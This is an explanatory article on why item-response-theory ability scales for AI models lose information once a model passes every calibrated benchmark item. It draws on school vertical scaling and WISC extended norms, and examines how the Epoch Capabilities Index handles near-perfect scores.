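# Extending AI ability scales above the hardest calibrated benchmark items

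## Ability scales and the model that passes every item

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which developers and outside evaluators score AI models. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so a benchmark can measure progress only while the best models still fail some of it. Most benchmarks eventually become saturated, meaning that the best models are at or near the highest attainable score. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a paper from LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, cites a survey that found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks for language models.

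Ability scales are meant to keep measuring AI models after they have reached the top of individual benchmarks. They place models and test items on one line, so that analysts can compare two models that never took the same test. The method comes from item response theory, the branch of statistics that many large testing programmes use to build and score examinations. It works well in the middle of the line, but it has a weakness at the top that more computation can't fix. When a new model passes nearly every item whose difficulty is known, its results establish a minimum for its ability but give little information about how far above that minimum it is.

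### The response curve

An item is one scored task or question. Livingston (2020), in *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory*, an introduction from the American testing organisation ETS, gives the main assumption of the theory: the chance that a test taker answers an item correctly depends on a single characteristic of the test taker, called ability. A history test with questions on government, technology and art does not strictly meet this assumption, but it may come close enough for the method to work. The other quantities in the calculation describe the item. In the version that most AI scales follow there are two of them, and the chance of a pass is

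P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's slope, also called discrimination. Difficulty is the ability at which a model passes the item exactly half the time. With a slope of 1, a model passes 73% of the time when its ability is one unit above the item's difficulty, 88% at two units, and 95% at three. With a slope of 2, it passes 88% of the time at one unit above. The chance of passing approaches 1 as ability increases but never reaches it.

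Analysts can't observe θ, a or b directly, so they look for the values that make the table of passes and failures most probable. A calibrated item is one whose difficulty they have estimated this way from a mixture of passes and failures. The mixture is necessary because if every model gets the same result on an item, its estimated difficulty goes to plus or minus infinity. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) dropped all such items before fitting the curve to the answers of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks.

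Having few test takers also makes calibration less reliable. Livingston says that an adequate calibration with two quantities per item needs at least about 250 responses to each item, and that many experts would want more. Researchers rarely have that many AI models to test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and fitted each half separately. On one benchmark, the 25 items with the steepest slopes in the first half kept only 28% of that slope in the second. The figure rose to 68% when the team added mild assumptions about plausible slopes and difficulties. Apparent measurements on an AI ability scale therefore come partly from such assumptions, even well below the top of the scale.

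In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), from the research institute Epoch AI and from Google DeepMind, treat a whole benchmark as one item. The curve keeps its form, but it now gives the expected score on the benchmark, and difficulty becomes the ability at which a model would score 50%. Their table holds 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They combine benchmarks because each one covers only a narrow range of ability. Two early language models of very different ability would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems, and OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly perfect scores on WinoGrande, a much easier test of common sense, so either benchmark alone would make its pair look equal. The team concedes that one number cannot capture everything a model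 can do, but defends the simplification on the grounds that the resulting ranking broadly agrees with the experience of people who use the models.

### Linking and anchors

To put a new benchmark on an existing scale, a step called linking, analysts need models, people or items that the old and new benchmarks share. In Livingston's example, one group of test takers answers items 1–10 and 11–20, and another answers items 1–10 and 21–30. No one answers both 11–20 and 21–30, but the difficulties of these two sets can be compared because both groups answer items 1–10. Longer chains of such connections are also possible. AI benchmarks are usually linked through models that have taken both. Such a model is called a linking model if its scores on both benchmarks are informative, meaning not near 0% or 100%.

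Linking determines where items lie relative to one another, but it doesn't set the zero or the unit of the scale. The curve depends on ability and difficulty only through the product a(θ − b), so adding five to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions, and neither does halving them all while doubling every slope. Analysts therefore choose an anchor, which is a model, an item or a group of people whose value they fix to set the zero and the unit. Ho and colleagues, for example, give WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. School tests more often put the zero at the average of some population of pupils. When new results come in, analysts usually refit the scale by estimating all abilities and difficulties again, and everything except the anchored values may change.

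### A perfect score has no finite estimate

Take a test of 20 items, all of difficulty 0 and slope 1. Real tests are more varied, but this one is simple enough to work out by hand, and nothing essential depends on its simplicity. The best estimate of a model's ability is the value at which the predicted pass rate equals the observed one, which for k passes gives

θ = ln(k / (20 − k))

A model with 10 passes gets 0, one with 15 passes gets 1.10 and one with 19 passes gets 2.94. For 20 passes, the formula divides by zero.

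The usual method of estimating ability, maximum likelihood, gives no finite estimate for a model that passes every item. The likelihood is the probability of the observed record, treated as a function of ability θ, and the estimate is the ability at which it is highest. At that point the slope of its logarithm is zero. The slope is the sum over all items of a(u − P), where a is the item's discrimination, P is the probability of passing it at ability θ, and u is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Passes contribute positive terms and failures negative ones. If the model has passed everything, each term is a(1 − P), which is positive at every finite ability, so the likelihood keeps rising as θ grows and has no peak.

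The Council of Europe's *Item Response Theory* gives a cruder picture of the same fact, treating items as cut points on a line. Everyone to the right of the last cut answers every item correctly, so the items cannot distinguish among them.

Programs that fit such scales have to guard against perfect scores. Baker's textbook *The Basics of Item Response Theory* explains that they remove the test taker from the analysis and print a row of asterisks in place of an ability estimate. Briggs's *Person Parameter Estimation in IRT*, a teaching text written with the AI tool Claude Code, gives a real example. Of 1,500 pupils who took 31 mathematics items from a Colorado state test, two answered all 31 correctly, and the software estimated their ability as infinite.

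Infinity here means only that each higher value fits a little better than the one before, though the improvement eventually becomes tiny. It is not a finding about the pupils. The table gives the figures for the 20-item test, with the likelihood of a perfect record in the third column.

| Ability θ | Chance of passing one item | Chance of passing all 20 | Fisher information | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
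| 0 | 0.50 | 0.000001 | 5.00 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.002 | 3.93 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 2.10 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 2.74 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 4.50 |

A perfect record is very good evidence against an ability of 1 and fair evidence against 2. It is almost useless for distinguishing 5 from 6, since a model at either level would probably pass every item.

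The last two columns put this in general terms. Fisher information measures how sharply a result can separate abilities that lie close together. For one item it is

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

and for a test it is the sum over the items. The product P(1 − P) is largest, at one quarter, when the model has an even chance of passing. Above the item it shrinks quickly: from about three units up, each further unit of ability divides it by roughly 2.7. The standard error, the usual measure of how far an estimate would scatter if one could repeat the test, is one over the square root of the information. In the middle of the example, at 10 passes, the information is 5 and the standard error 0.45. At 19 passes P is 0.95, the information has fallen to 0.95 and the standard error has risen to 1.03.

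A steep slope makes an item more informative only at abilities near the item's difficulty. If the 20 items had slope 2 instead of 1, they would provide four times as much information at ability 0 but less than a quarter as much at ability 3. The ceiling of the scale is the region where a model passes nearly all calibrated items, so that they no longer distinguish between models. It begins soon above the hardest item's difficulty, and sooner for steep items than for shallow ones.

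Evaluators can use the same fact to test models lower on the scale with fewer items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose items one at a time for each model, picking the most informative item at the current estimate of the model's ability. For several of their benchmarks, about ten items were enough to recover the score on the full set, a 97–99% reduction in the number of items. The procedure needs items near the model's level. If a model is far above the hardest item, even the most informative item available provides little information about its ability.

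A perfect score still gives a firm lower bound on ability. The natural 95% lower bound is the ability at which a model would pass all 20 items just 5% of the time. That requires a pass rate of 86.1% on each item, which corresponds to θ = 1.82. There is no similar upper bound, because no ability is so high that a perfect score would be surprising. As Livingston says of a test taker who gets every answer right, "we don't know how high" the ability is, and finding out would take a more difficult test.

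Passing more items of the same difficulty raises the lower bound on the model's ability, but slowly. A perfect score on 200 items instead of 20 would raise it by about 2.4 units, from 1.82 to 4.19. Even this gain assumes that the curve relating ability to pass rate is exactly right at pass rates of 98% and above, where a few defective items would make it inaccurate.

This asymmetry matters for safety decisions. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* notes that developers and governments use evaluations to judge which systems may need stronger safeguards. If a developer sets a safety threshold at ability 1.5 on the example scale, a perfect score is good evidence that the model has crossed it. But if the threshold is 4, the same score cannot show that the model is still below it, which is often what the developer would like to claim.

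A percentage score hides how uncertain a perfect scorer's ability is. Livingston points out that a perfect scorer's result is very uncertain when the scale reports ability, but hardly uncertain when it reports the number of correct answers on a reference set of items, since the person would probably get those right again. The percentage estimates only how the model would do on more items like these.

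### Four remedies and four answers

Infinite values are awkward to print and can't be averaged, so psychometricians have developed several ways to give perfect scorers a finite number. Four common ones give these results in the example, with a column for 19 passes to show how each treats a neighbouring score.

| Method | Estimate at 19/20 | Estimate at 20/20 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood alone | 2.94 | none |
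| Normal prior, standard deviation 1 | 1.81 | 2.13 |
| Normal prior, standard deviation 2 | 2.44 | 3.18 |
| Warm's weighted likelihood | 2.56 | 3.71 |
| Perfect score counted as 19.7 | 2.94 | 4.18 |

A prior is an assumption about abilities made before any item is scored. The usual choice is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as if the test taker were drawn at random from a population with that distribution. The analyst multiplies the likelihood by this curve and takes the highest point of the product. The product has a peak because the bell curve falls faster than the likelihood rises. In the example, the peak is where 20(1 − P) = θ, which gives θ ≈ 2.13. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compute their language models' abilities this way. Some analysts use the mean of the product instead of its peak. Briggs describes both methods and warns that the mean pulls estimates towards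 the centre. In the Colorado data, estimates based on the mean had a standard deviation of 0.92, compared with 1.16 for those based on the likelihood alone.

Widening the bell curve to a standard deviation of 2 weakens its pull on the ability estimate. The condition becomes 20(1 − P) = θ/4, and the estimate rises to about 3.18, even though the model and the items are the same.

Thomas Warm's 1989 method looks more neutral because it assumes no population. Likelihood estimates lie, on average, slightly too far from the middle of the test, and Warm removed the largest part of this bias by multiplying the likelihood by a weight. For the response curve used here, the weight is the square root of the Fisher information. Both fall toward zero far above the items, so the weighted likelihood has a peak even when every answer is correct. *wle {irtoys}*, Partchev's documentation for one software version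 of the method, lists finite estimates for all-correct and all-wrong records as a property of the method. In the example, the weight has the same effect as adding half a pass and half a failure to the record, so the odds are 20.5 to 0.5 and the estimate is ln 41, or 3.71.

Within the range that the items cover, the correction is harmless. Linacre (2007), in *Warm's Mean Weighted Likelihood Estimates (WLE) of Rasch Measures*, observes that it usually moves an estimate by less than its standard error. At a perfect score, however, it replaces an infinite estimate with a finite one by adding half a failure that was never observed.

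The most direct remedy is to adjust the score. Winsteps, a widely used program by the same John Michael Linacre, subtracts 0.3 from a perfect score and estimates ability from the result. For a perfect score on 20 items, the estimate is ln(19.7/0.3), or 4.18. The manual page *EXTRSCORE= extreme score adjustment for extreme measures = 0.3* says that there is no correct size for the adjustment and gives 0.1 to 0.5 as the reasonable range. It also mentions that the statistician Joseph Berkson recommended 0.5, while work by John Tukey pointed to 0.167. In the 20-item example, the estimate ranges from 3.66 with an adjustment of 0.5 to 5.29 with an adjustment of 0.1.

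The four estimates for the same record thus range from 2.13 to 4.18 with ordinary settings. This difference matters for prediction. For a new item of difficulty 4 and slope 1, the estimates imply pass rates of about 13%, 31%, 43% and 55%. The record of 20 passes out of 20 is compatible with all of these rates and with much higher ones. The data provide only a lower bound on ability, and the choice of remedy determines where the estimate falls above it.

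Wright (1998), in *Estimating Rasch Measures for Extreme Scores*, collected eight approaches and called most of the difference between them hair-splitting. His rule of thumb places a perfect score 1.0 to 1.2 units above the score one point lower, which is between 3.94 and 4.14 in his example, and he asks anyone who goes further for a convincing justification. He explains that all eight approaches rest on the same idea. A tester would not have given someone this test unless they thought it suited that person, so a perfect scorer is probably only a little above the test's range.

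This is sensible for a school, because teachers choose tests to fit their classes, perfect scores are rare, and a somewhat arbitrary value for two pupils in 1,500 does little harm. The argument is much weaker for frontier AI models. Evaluators run an established benchmark on a new model partly because earlier models were tested on it, and they may have good reason to expect that it will be too easy for the new one. The models with perfect scores are also the ones people most want to measure. A bell curve fitted to older models has the same defect, because a new frontier model is hardly a random draw from its predecessors.

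Under the prior with standard deviation 1, every model that passes all 20 items receives an estimate of 2.13, whether its real ability is 3 or 30. If developers released a series of better and better models, the estimates would rise to 2.13 and stop, and a reader of the chart could mistake this ceiling for a slowdown in progress. If the evaluators then added 20 more easy items and the models passed those too, the estimate would rise to 2.65 without any change in the models. With 200 easy items, all passed, the estimate would be 3.91. The prior would then have pulled it below 4.19, the 95% lower bound for that record, and a model of ability 3.91 would have only about a 2% chance of passing all 200 items.

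Adding error bars does not make the estimate reliable either. Wright calls the standard errors of extreme scores indefinite, though he offers formulas for reporting a value anyway. The information formula gives a standard error of 1.84 at 4.18, so a conventional 95% interval would run from about 0.6 to 7.8. The data support a higher lower bound than this and no upper bound at all. Reporting the ability as "at least 1.82" is less convenient but more accurate.

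The remedies all work with the same 20 passes, but how the model achieved them may give more information about its ability. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tests this on past data. The team kept only correct transcripts, from items that the three strongest earlier models had all solved, so that passing an item could not distinguish the models. A language model judge compared pairs of these transcripts, and the team used the comparisons to predict each newer model's ability on harder items that the judge had not seen. The mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every newer model the average ability of the earlier ones.

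That is much better than having no information, but it does not set a new upper bound. It works only if the relation between solution style and ability stays the same from one generation of models to the next. That relation changed in early 2025, when the first models trained for extended reasoning appeared, and judges calibrated on earlier models underestimated the new models' mathematical ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units. This is the kind of jump an ability scale is most needed to detect.

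### All passed, nearly all passed, and one hard item failed

Three records look alike on a leaderboard and call for different readings.

When a model has passed every calibrated item, the result to report is a lower bound on its ability, and its record can't be used to place other items on the scale. Linacre's *Extreme scores* describes how Winsteps drops perfect scorers while it estimates item difficulties, then gives those scorers an imputed value. Suppose a model that scored 20 out of 20 on the old test passes half the items on a new, harder one. The new items then lie at about the model's ability, but that ability is known only to be above 1.82, so the same is true of the items' difficulty. The model therefore cannot serve as a linking model, however many new items it attempts.

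Unlike a model that passes all 20 items, one that passes 19 has an ability estimate, 2.94, and an upper bound, 5.97. An ability above that bound would produce at least one failure less than 5% of the time. The matching lower bound is 1.29, so a single failure turns an open-ended range into one nearly five units wide. The upper bound is much farther from the estimate than the lower bound is, which "2.94 plus or minus 1.03" does not show. One more pass also changes the estimate far more here than in the middle of the scale. Going from 10 passes to 11 raises it by 0.20, while going from 18 to 19 raises it by 0.75. Two models that differ by one lucky answer can therefore look clearly different in ability. It helps if evaluators report how close each model is to passing every item. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several cognitive skills, reports the share of items on which each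 tested configuration gets a perfect score, and that share is small for every configuration.

The third record is the most misleading because it yields a plausible estimate. In this record, a model passes the 20 easy items and fails an added item of difficulty 5 and slope 1. The likelihood now peaks at an ability of 4.17, with a standard error of about 1.4. Had the model passed the hard item, there would again be no finite estimate. Only that one failure limits the estimate from above, and it may have had little to do with ability. A model with an ability of 6 would still fail this item 27% of the time by chance. The answer key may also be wrong, in which case every sufficiently able model fails the item, and the true record is a perfect score on 20 sound items, which sets no upper bound on ability.

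A wrong answer key for an easy item causes the same problem in another way. If one of the original 20 items has a wrong key, a model that answers every item correctly scores only 19. Every strong model then gets an ability estimate of 2.94, with a finite standard error and no sign that anything is wrong. Ho and colleagues note that errors in whole benchmarks can likewise make scores level off below 100%.

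Statistical methods offer some protection. Adding a slip parameter to the curve makes the chance of a pass level off below 1 even for the most able model, so an occasional failure on an easy item has less effect on the estimated ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried such a curve, but it did not improve the fit enough to justify the extra parameters on any of their eight benchmarks. They also used person-fit statistics, which measure how improbable a pattern of answers is at the estimated ability and can flag a model that fails easy items while passing hard ones. But the curve predicts failure on the hardest item, so a person-fit statistic for a single model's record will not detect a faulty answer key there.

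The remaining option is to inspect the item. Rerunning it several times helps identify chance failures, since a model of ability 6 would pass on most attempts. The model will keep failing if the answer key is wrong or if the task is beyond its ability. To tell these two cases apart, someone competent has to read the question, the model's answer and the answer on file.

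## School and intelligence tests extended at the top

A pupil who answers everything correctly on a grade 3 test can take the harder grade 4 test. But the two scores are not directly comparable, because the tests differ in content and difficulty, as Briggs explains in *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt*. Vertical scaling links the tests of successive grades so that all their scores lie on one scale. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone published a method for it in 1925. Interest in tracking pupils' growth across grades rose after the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, according to *Module 31 Scaling I Overview of Procedures* (2010), from the American National Council on Measurement in Education.

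Intelligence tests for children have no higher-grade version to borrow harder items from. The publisher of the best-known one, the Wechsler scale, raised its ceiling by assigning new, higher scores to answers on the existing items.

### Joining the tests of successive grades

Briggs and Weeks (2009), in *The Sensitivity of Value-Added Modeling*, give an example with two reading tests. Fourth-grade pupils answer 50 items and fifth-grade pupils answer 50, and 15 of the items appear on both tests. The analyst first calibrates each test on its own pupils, which gives two scales with different zeros and units. Each shared item now has two difficulties, b₄ on the fourth-grade scale and b₅ on the fifth-grade scale. Since the item itself is the same, a straight line should convert one into the other:

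b₄ = A·b₅ + B

A adjusts the unit of the scale and B adjusts its zero. The two sets of estimated difficulties never match exactly, so analysts usually choose the A and B that bring the two predicted score curves for the shared items as close together as possible. They then apply the same constants to every fifth-grade pupil's ability. Suppose the shared items have an average difficulty of 0.2 on the fourth-grade scale and −0.3 on the fifth-grade scale, and A is 1. Then B is 0.5, and a fifth-grade pupil at 0 on the original scale moves to 0.5 on the joint one.

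The constants would be easy to compute if the same pupils took both tests, but Briggs and Weeks say this is not generally feasible. Another option is to calibrate both tests in a single run, with a separate ability distribution for each grade. The example then has 85 distinct items, and the 15 that appear on both tests put the two grades on the same scale.

Grade 6 joins the scale through a different set of items that it shares with grade 5. Its scores go through two conversions:

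θ₄ = A₄₅(A₅₆·θ₆ + B₅₆) + B₄₅

Each conversion contains some error, and scores from higher grades pass through more conversions. If every A is exactly 1 and the errors in the links are independent, the standard error of the whole chain is

SE = √(s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²)

where s₁ to sₖ are the standard errors of the k links. With an error of 0.05 in each, four links give 0.10 and seven give 0.13. The total grows more slowly than the number of links because some errors cancel. If they all pointed in the same direction, seven links would be off by 0.35. An error in A does a different kind of damage, since it stretches or compresses every distance in the grades above.

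### Eight scales from the same answers

The statistical choices made in building a scale add uncertainty beyond linking error. In *The Impact of Vertical Scaling Decisions on Growth Interpretations* (2009), Briggs and Weeks built eight vertical scales from the answers two cohorts of Colorado pupils gave on the state reading test from 2003 to 2006. One cohort went from grade 3 to grade 6, the other from grade 4 to grade 7. The amount of growth on each scale depended on how much these choices had "stretched" or "compressed" it, but growth slowed in the higher grades on all eight.

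*Vertical Scaling in Value-Added Models for Student Learning*, an earlier conference paper by Briggs, Weeks and Wiley (2008), reports figures for eight scales of the same kind. It used data from about 56,000 pupils for each combination of grade and year. The tests that one cohort took in successive years had no items in common, so the team had to link neighbouring grades within a year and then the same grade across two years. Connecting grade 3 in 2003 to grade 7 in 2006 took seven links. Each link used 9 to 20 multiple-choice items and at most four items with written answers.

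The eight scales came from three choices with two options each. The response curve either gave all items the same slope or let slopes vary and allowed for guessing on multiple-choice items. The team linked the tests either separately at every step or with a hybrid method, which calibrated two years' tests for the same grade together. They estimated pupils' abilities either by maximum likelihood or as the mean after applying a prior. The table gives the results in logits, the log-odds units of the ability scale. The grade 3 average was within 0.08 of zero on every scale.

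| Slopes | Linking | Ability estimate | Grade 7 average | Standard deviation, grade 3 to grade 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Separate | Prior | 0.77 | 0.74 to 0.59 |
| Equal | Separate | Likelihood | 0.77 | 0.94 to 0.64 |
| Varying | Separate | Prior | 1.16 | 0.93 to 1.00 |
| Varying | Separate | Likelihood | 1.16 | 1.20 to 1.13 |
| Equal | Hybrid | Prior | 0.85 | 0.70 to 0.58 |
| Equal | Hybrid | Likelihood | 0.86 | 0.93 to 0.64 |
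| Varying | Hybrid | Prior | 1.10 | 0.84 to 0.97 |
| Varying | Hybrid | Likelihood | 1.10 | 1.10 to 1.10 |

The highest grade 7 average on any scale is about 50% above the lowest, for the same pupils and answers. This gap of 0.39 logits is three times the chain error of 0.13 in the invented example above, and the standard error of any one scale would not include it. The problem is worse near the top because there is less growth to measure. Between grades 6 and 7 the average rose by only 0.06 to 0.14 logits, depending on the scale, so a linking error of 0.05 could account for much of the rise.

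Dividing growth by the spread of scores within a grade removes some, but not all, of the disagreement. On that measure, growth from grade 3 to grade 4 ranged from 0.31 to 0.51. Part of the difference came from the prior, which narrows the spread and so makes the same growth larger relative to it.

In *The Sensitivity of Value-Added Modeling*, Briggs and Weeks found that the choice of scale hardly affected the order of schools by their estimated effect on pupils, but it did affect how many schools stood out from the average. In the conference paper, the number of schools reliably above average in grade 4 ranged from 207 to 271 out of 941, depending on the scale. Rankings of individual pupils by their growth were much less stable than rankings of schools. For one pair of scales, the correlation between the pupil rankings fell to 0.525.

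The choice of linking items also affects how much growth a scale shows. Student, Briggs and Davis (2025), in *Growth across Grades and Common Item Grade Alignment in Vertical Scaling*, found this in data from a commercial mathematics test for grades 3 to 7. Growth from one grade to the next looked much larger when the linking items came from the upper grade's material than when they came from the lower grade's, and a mixture gave results in between. It was also less certain that the upper-grade items measured the same thing in both grades. A plausible reason is that younger pupils have not yet been taught the material, so the items exaggerate the gap in general ability. AI benchmarks could have the same defect if developers started training models for a type of task between one generation and the next.

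### Spread at the higher grades

In the table, the standard deviation of scores shrinks from grade 3 to grade 7 when the model uses equal slopes, but grows when it uses varying slopes and a prior. Whether pupils appear to become more alike as they move up the school therefore depends on the model.

Since the 1980s, psychometricians had argued about scale shrinkage, in which scales based on item response theory appeared to show less variation in higher grades, while traditional methods mostly showed more. Briggs and Weeks recount that several researchers suspected the cause was poor ability estimates for very low and very high scorers. Early software estimated abilities and item difficulties jointly, which can bias both. Later studies with a different estimation method found no consistent shrinkage, so the earlier results may have reflected estimation problems at the ends of the scale rather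 than how children develop.

Dadey and Briggs (2012), in *A Meta-Analysis of Growth Trends from Vertically Scaled Assessments*, collected test score averages and standard deviations for grades 3 to 8 from 16 American states. They found limited evidence that the spread of scores shrank in higher grades for reading, and almost none for mathematics. Slowing growth was much more common, occurring in 15 of the 16 states for reading and in 14 for mathematics. In mathematics, average growth fell from 0.53 standard deviations between grades 3 and 4 to 0.33 between grades 7 and 8.

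The scores do not necessarily show that children learn more slowly as they get older, because two of the states adjusted them. According to the technical manuals, the linked scale in these states put the average in a higher grade below the average in the grade beneath it. The states and their contractors then adjusted the upper grade's scores so that its average followed a smooth curve through the other grades. Dadey and Briggs point out that if such adjustments are allowed, a state could produce any pattern of growth it wanted. The scores would still rank pupils, but the differences between scores would have no fixed meaning.

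The same objection applies to an AI ability scale if its builders adjust the upper end to match the progress they expect. A smooth curve through the older results is then not evidence that progress has been smooth.

### Extended norms for gifted children

The Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children (WISC) consists of short subtests that a psychologist gives to one child at a time. Its scores compare the child with others of the same age. Subtest scores have an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. Composite scores, including full-scale IQ, combine subtest scores and have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The test's norms are the tables that convert raw points into these scores.

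On the WISC's standard norms, no subtest score can exceed 19. In 2008 the publisher issued extended norms for the fourth edition (WISC-IV), raising the maximum to 28 for subtests and 210 for composites. *Technical Report #6 Extended Norms* (Raiford, Courville and colleagues, 2019) did the same for the fifth edition, at the request of the National Association for Gifted Children.

The extension needed no new items because young children could reach the old maximum score well before they ran out of raw points. On Block Design, a subtest in which children copy patterns with blocks, a child who has just turned six gets a 19 for 39 to 41 points. The new table gives scores from 20 to 28 for 42 to 58 points. Older children have less room above the old maximum. On Visual Puzzles, a child aged eleven and a half gets a 19 for 27 points, a 21 for 28, and a 23, the highest score available, for 29. If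 scores follow the bell curve, those last two points change the child's rank from about one in 740 to one in 136,000. One lucky answer therefore makes a large difference, as it does for a model that has passed nearly every item.

The norms at the top of these scales are based on very few children. Williams, Weiss and Rolfhus (2003), in *WISC–IV Technical Report #2 Psychometric Properties*, describe a norm sample of 2,200 children in eleven age groups of 200. If one child in 740 scores at or above the old maximum of a given subtest, most age groups would contain no such child. Only one child in the sample reached 151 on the General Ability Index, a composite that leaves out the memory and speed subtests, and none had a full-scale IQ of 150 or more. In the WISC-V sample, also of 2,200, Raiford and colleagues counted 16 children with at least one composite score of 150 or higher.

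The team supplemented the WISC-V sample with 108 highly gifted children aged 6 to 16, about ten for each year of age. Finding them took years, partly because psychologists could identify suitable children only after the publisher released the WISC-V with its regular norms. The new norms raised full-scale IQ for 43% of the group, though the group's average rose only from 134.9 to 136.3. The highest full-scale IQ rose from 156 to 162, still far below 210.

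Scores that high depend on the assumption that IQ still follows a bell curve. The publisher calculates that one child in 20 million would have an IQ of 180 or more. On the same curve, about one in nine trillion would reach 210. No sample could test the assumption at that level, because far fewer than nine trillion people have ever lived.

Some users of the WISC have objected that the extended norms rely on a small norm group instead of a large one and gain little. For full-scale IQ, the small rise in the average supports this objection. Extension is easier to justify for single composites, because the highest Verbal Comprehension score in the gifted group rose from 155 to 180, so the old maximum had been hiding real differences in performance. Raiford and colleagues themselves say the norms are "not useful for most children".

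Some people who test gifted children have also criticised the bell curve. The Gifted Development Center in Denver argued that a normal distribution would produce fewer than six children with IQs above 168 in all of Colorado's schools, but it had found more than 115 over ten years using an older test, the Stanford-Binet. Two of the five people who wrote the WISC-V report work there, yet the report's norms are consistent with the normal curve. The Denver count is not decisive, because families seek out such a centre and the children it saw over ten years came from more than one year's school population. Very high ability may be more common than the curve predicts, or the Stanford-Binet may have given scores that were too high.

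### From pupils to AI models

Extended norms do not transfer to AI. An IQ of 180 has a meaning, however uncertain, because it describes how rare a score is among children of the same age. Frontier models are few, and developers build each new one to outperform the last, so there is no stable population whose upper tail an analyst could extrapolate. Extending an AI scale does require, as it did for school and intelligence tests, that the existing items still separate the strongest test takers. The items no longer do this for a model that has passed them all.

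Vertical scaling transfers more directly to AI benchmarks, but the links between tests can be weak for a different reason. Colorado had some 56,000 pupils per test but few shared items. AI benchmarks often have hundreds of items, but only a few models may connect them at the top. Those models may also share a developer or have similar training data. If they share an unusual strength on one kind of task, it can bias several links in the same direction, and the square-root formula will then underestimate the error.

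AI evaluators have an advantage over schools because a single model can take every test. It doesn't get tired, and a fixed version of it doesn't learn between sittings. Three of Colorado's seven links served only to connect tests from different years, and an evaluator who can still run the older models doesn't need such links. Evaluators can also refit a scale under several sets of assumptions, as Briggs and his colleagues did, and check whether an apparent acceleration holds under all of them.

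Even if models take every test, some scores may not be useful. Two benchmarks that are far apart in difficulty may have no linking model, so evaluators still need a chain of intermediate benchmarks with at least one linking model at each step.

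## The Epoch Capabilities Index near the ceiling of its benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a chain of this kind. As of June 2026, Epoch AI combined scores from 41 benchmarks to calculate it. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and measures all other models against them. In the index data of 1 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.5.

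At that level, many benchmarks provide little information. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. On Epoch AI's curves, a model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. A model at 162.5 should score about 80% on WeirdML and 97% on ARC-AGI, almost the maximum. A frontier model's position therefore depends on the few benchmarks that are hard enough, or have shallow enough slopes, to keep its scores below the ceiling, and on how the fitting method handles near-perfect scores on the rest.

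### From a penalty to flat priors

In the 2025 version of the method, Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks and fitted the curve by least squares. They chose the abilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the total squared difference between predicted and actual scores. Least squares alone has the same problem with perfect scores as maximum likelihood, because a higher ability always moves the predictions a little closer to 100%. The team therefore added a penalty, with a strength of 0.1, that grows with the square of the fitted values. For a model that scored 100%, raising the prediction from 98% to 99% reduces the squared error by only 0.0003, so even a weak penalty soon stops the fitted ability from rising. Like the bell-curve prior in the 20-item example, the penalty gives a perfect scorer a finite ability that depends largely on the analyst's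 setting.

By 1 December 2026, Epoch AI was using a Bayesian method instead. It keeps the response curve but produces a probability distribution for each model's ability. Epoch reports the mean as the model's score and the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile as a 90% interval. The priors for ability and difficulty are flat, with all values between −50 and 50 on an internal scale equally likely, so they do not pull estimates for strong models back towards the middle.

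Epoch AI probably made the change after 1 September 2026. In an analysis of index data from that day, it still used 500 bootstrap samples, which are repeated fits to randomly resampled results. In November, Epoch AI's FAQ still listed four benchmark results per model as the only requirement, whatever the scores.

The two methods can behave very differently at the ceiling. If a model has only near-perfect scores, so does every bootstrap sample, and a penalty leads to roughly the same ability estimate each time. The interval is then narrow even though the data contain little information about the model's ability. Flat priors avoid this, but on their own they would let a perfect scorer's estimate rise to the arbitrary limit of 50.

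### A perfect score entered as 99.9%

In practice, an adjustment to the scores stops the estimate much earlier. Epoch uses a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, to describe how far scores scatter around the predicted value. A beta distribution can't produce exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch first clips all scores to the range 0.001 to 0.999. A score of 100% therefore enters the calculation as 99.9%, as if the missing tenth of a percentage point were a real shortfall. At a very high ability, the predicted score is so close to 100% that even this shortfall is improbable, so the likelihood peaks at some lower ability and falls beyond it.

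The peak's location depends partly on where Epoch clips scores. Suppose a benchmark has ARC-AGI's difficulty and slope, and its scores scatter around a prediction of 50% with a standard deviation of 0.1, the typical value in Epoch's prior. With no other evidence, a perfect score gives a best estimate of about 166.5. The estimate would be 162.7 if Epoch clipped scores at 99%, and 168.8 if it clipped them at 99.99%.

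Further perfect scores make this estimate look more certain than it is. One perfect score gives a standard error of about 4.6 points. With sixteen perfect scores on identical benchmarks, the estimate would still be 166.5, but the standard error would fall to about 1.2. In the 20-item example, more passes raised the lower bound but set no upper bound. Here they would also appear to set an upper bound, but only because of the clip.

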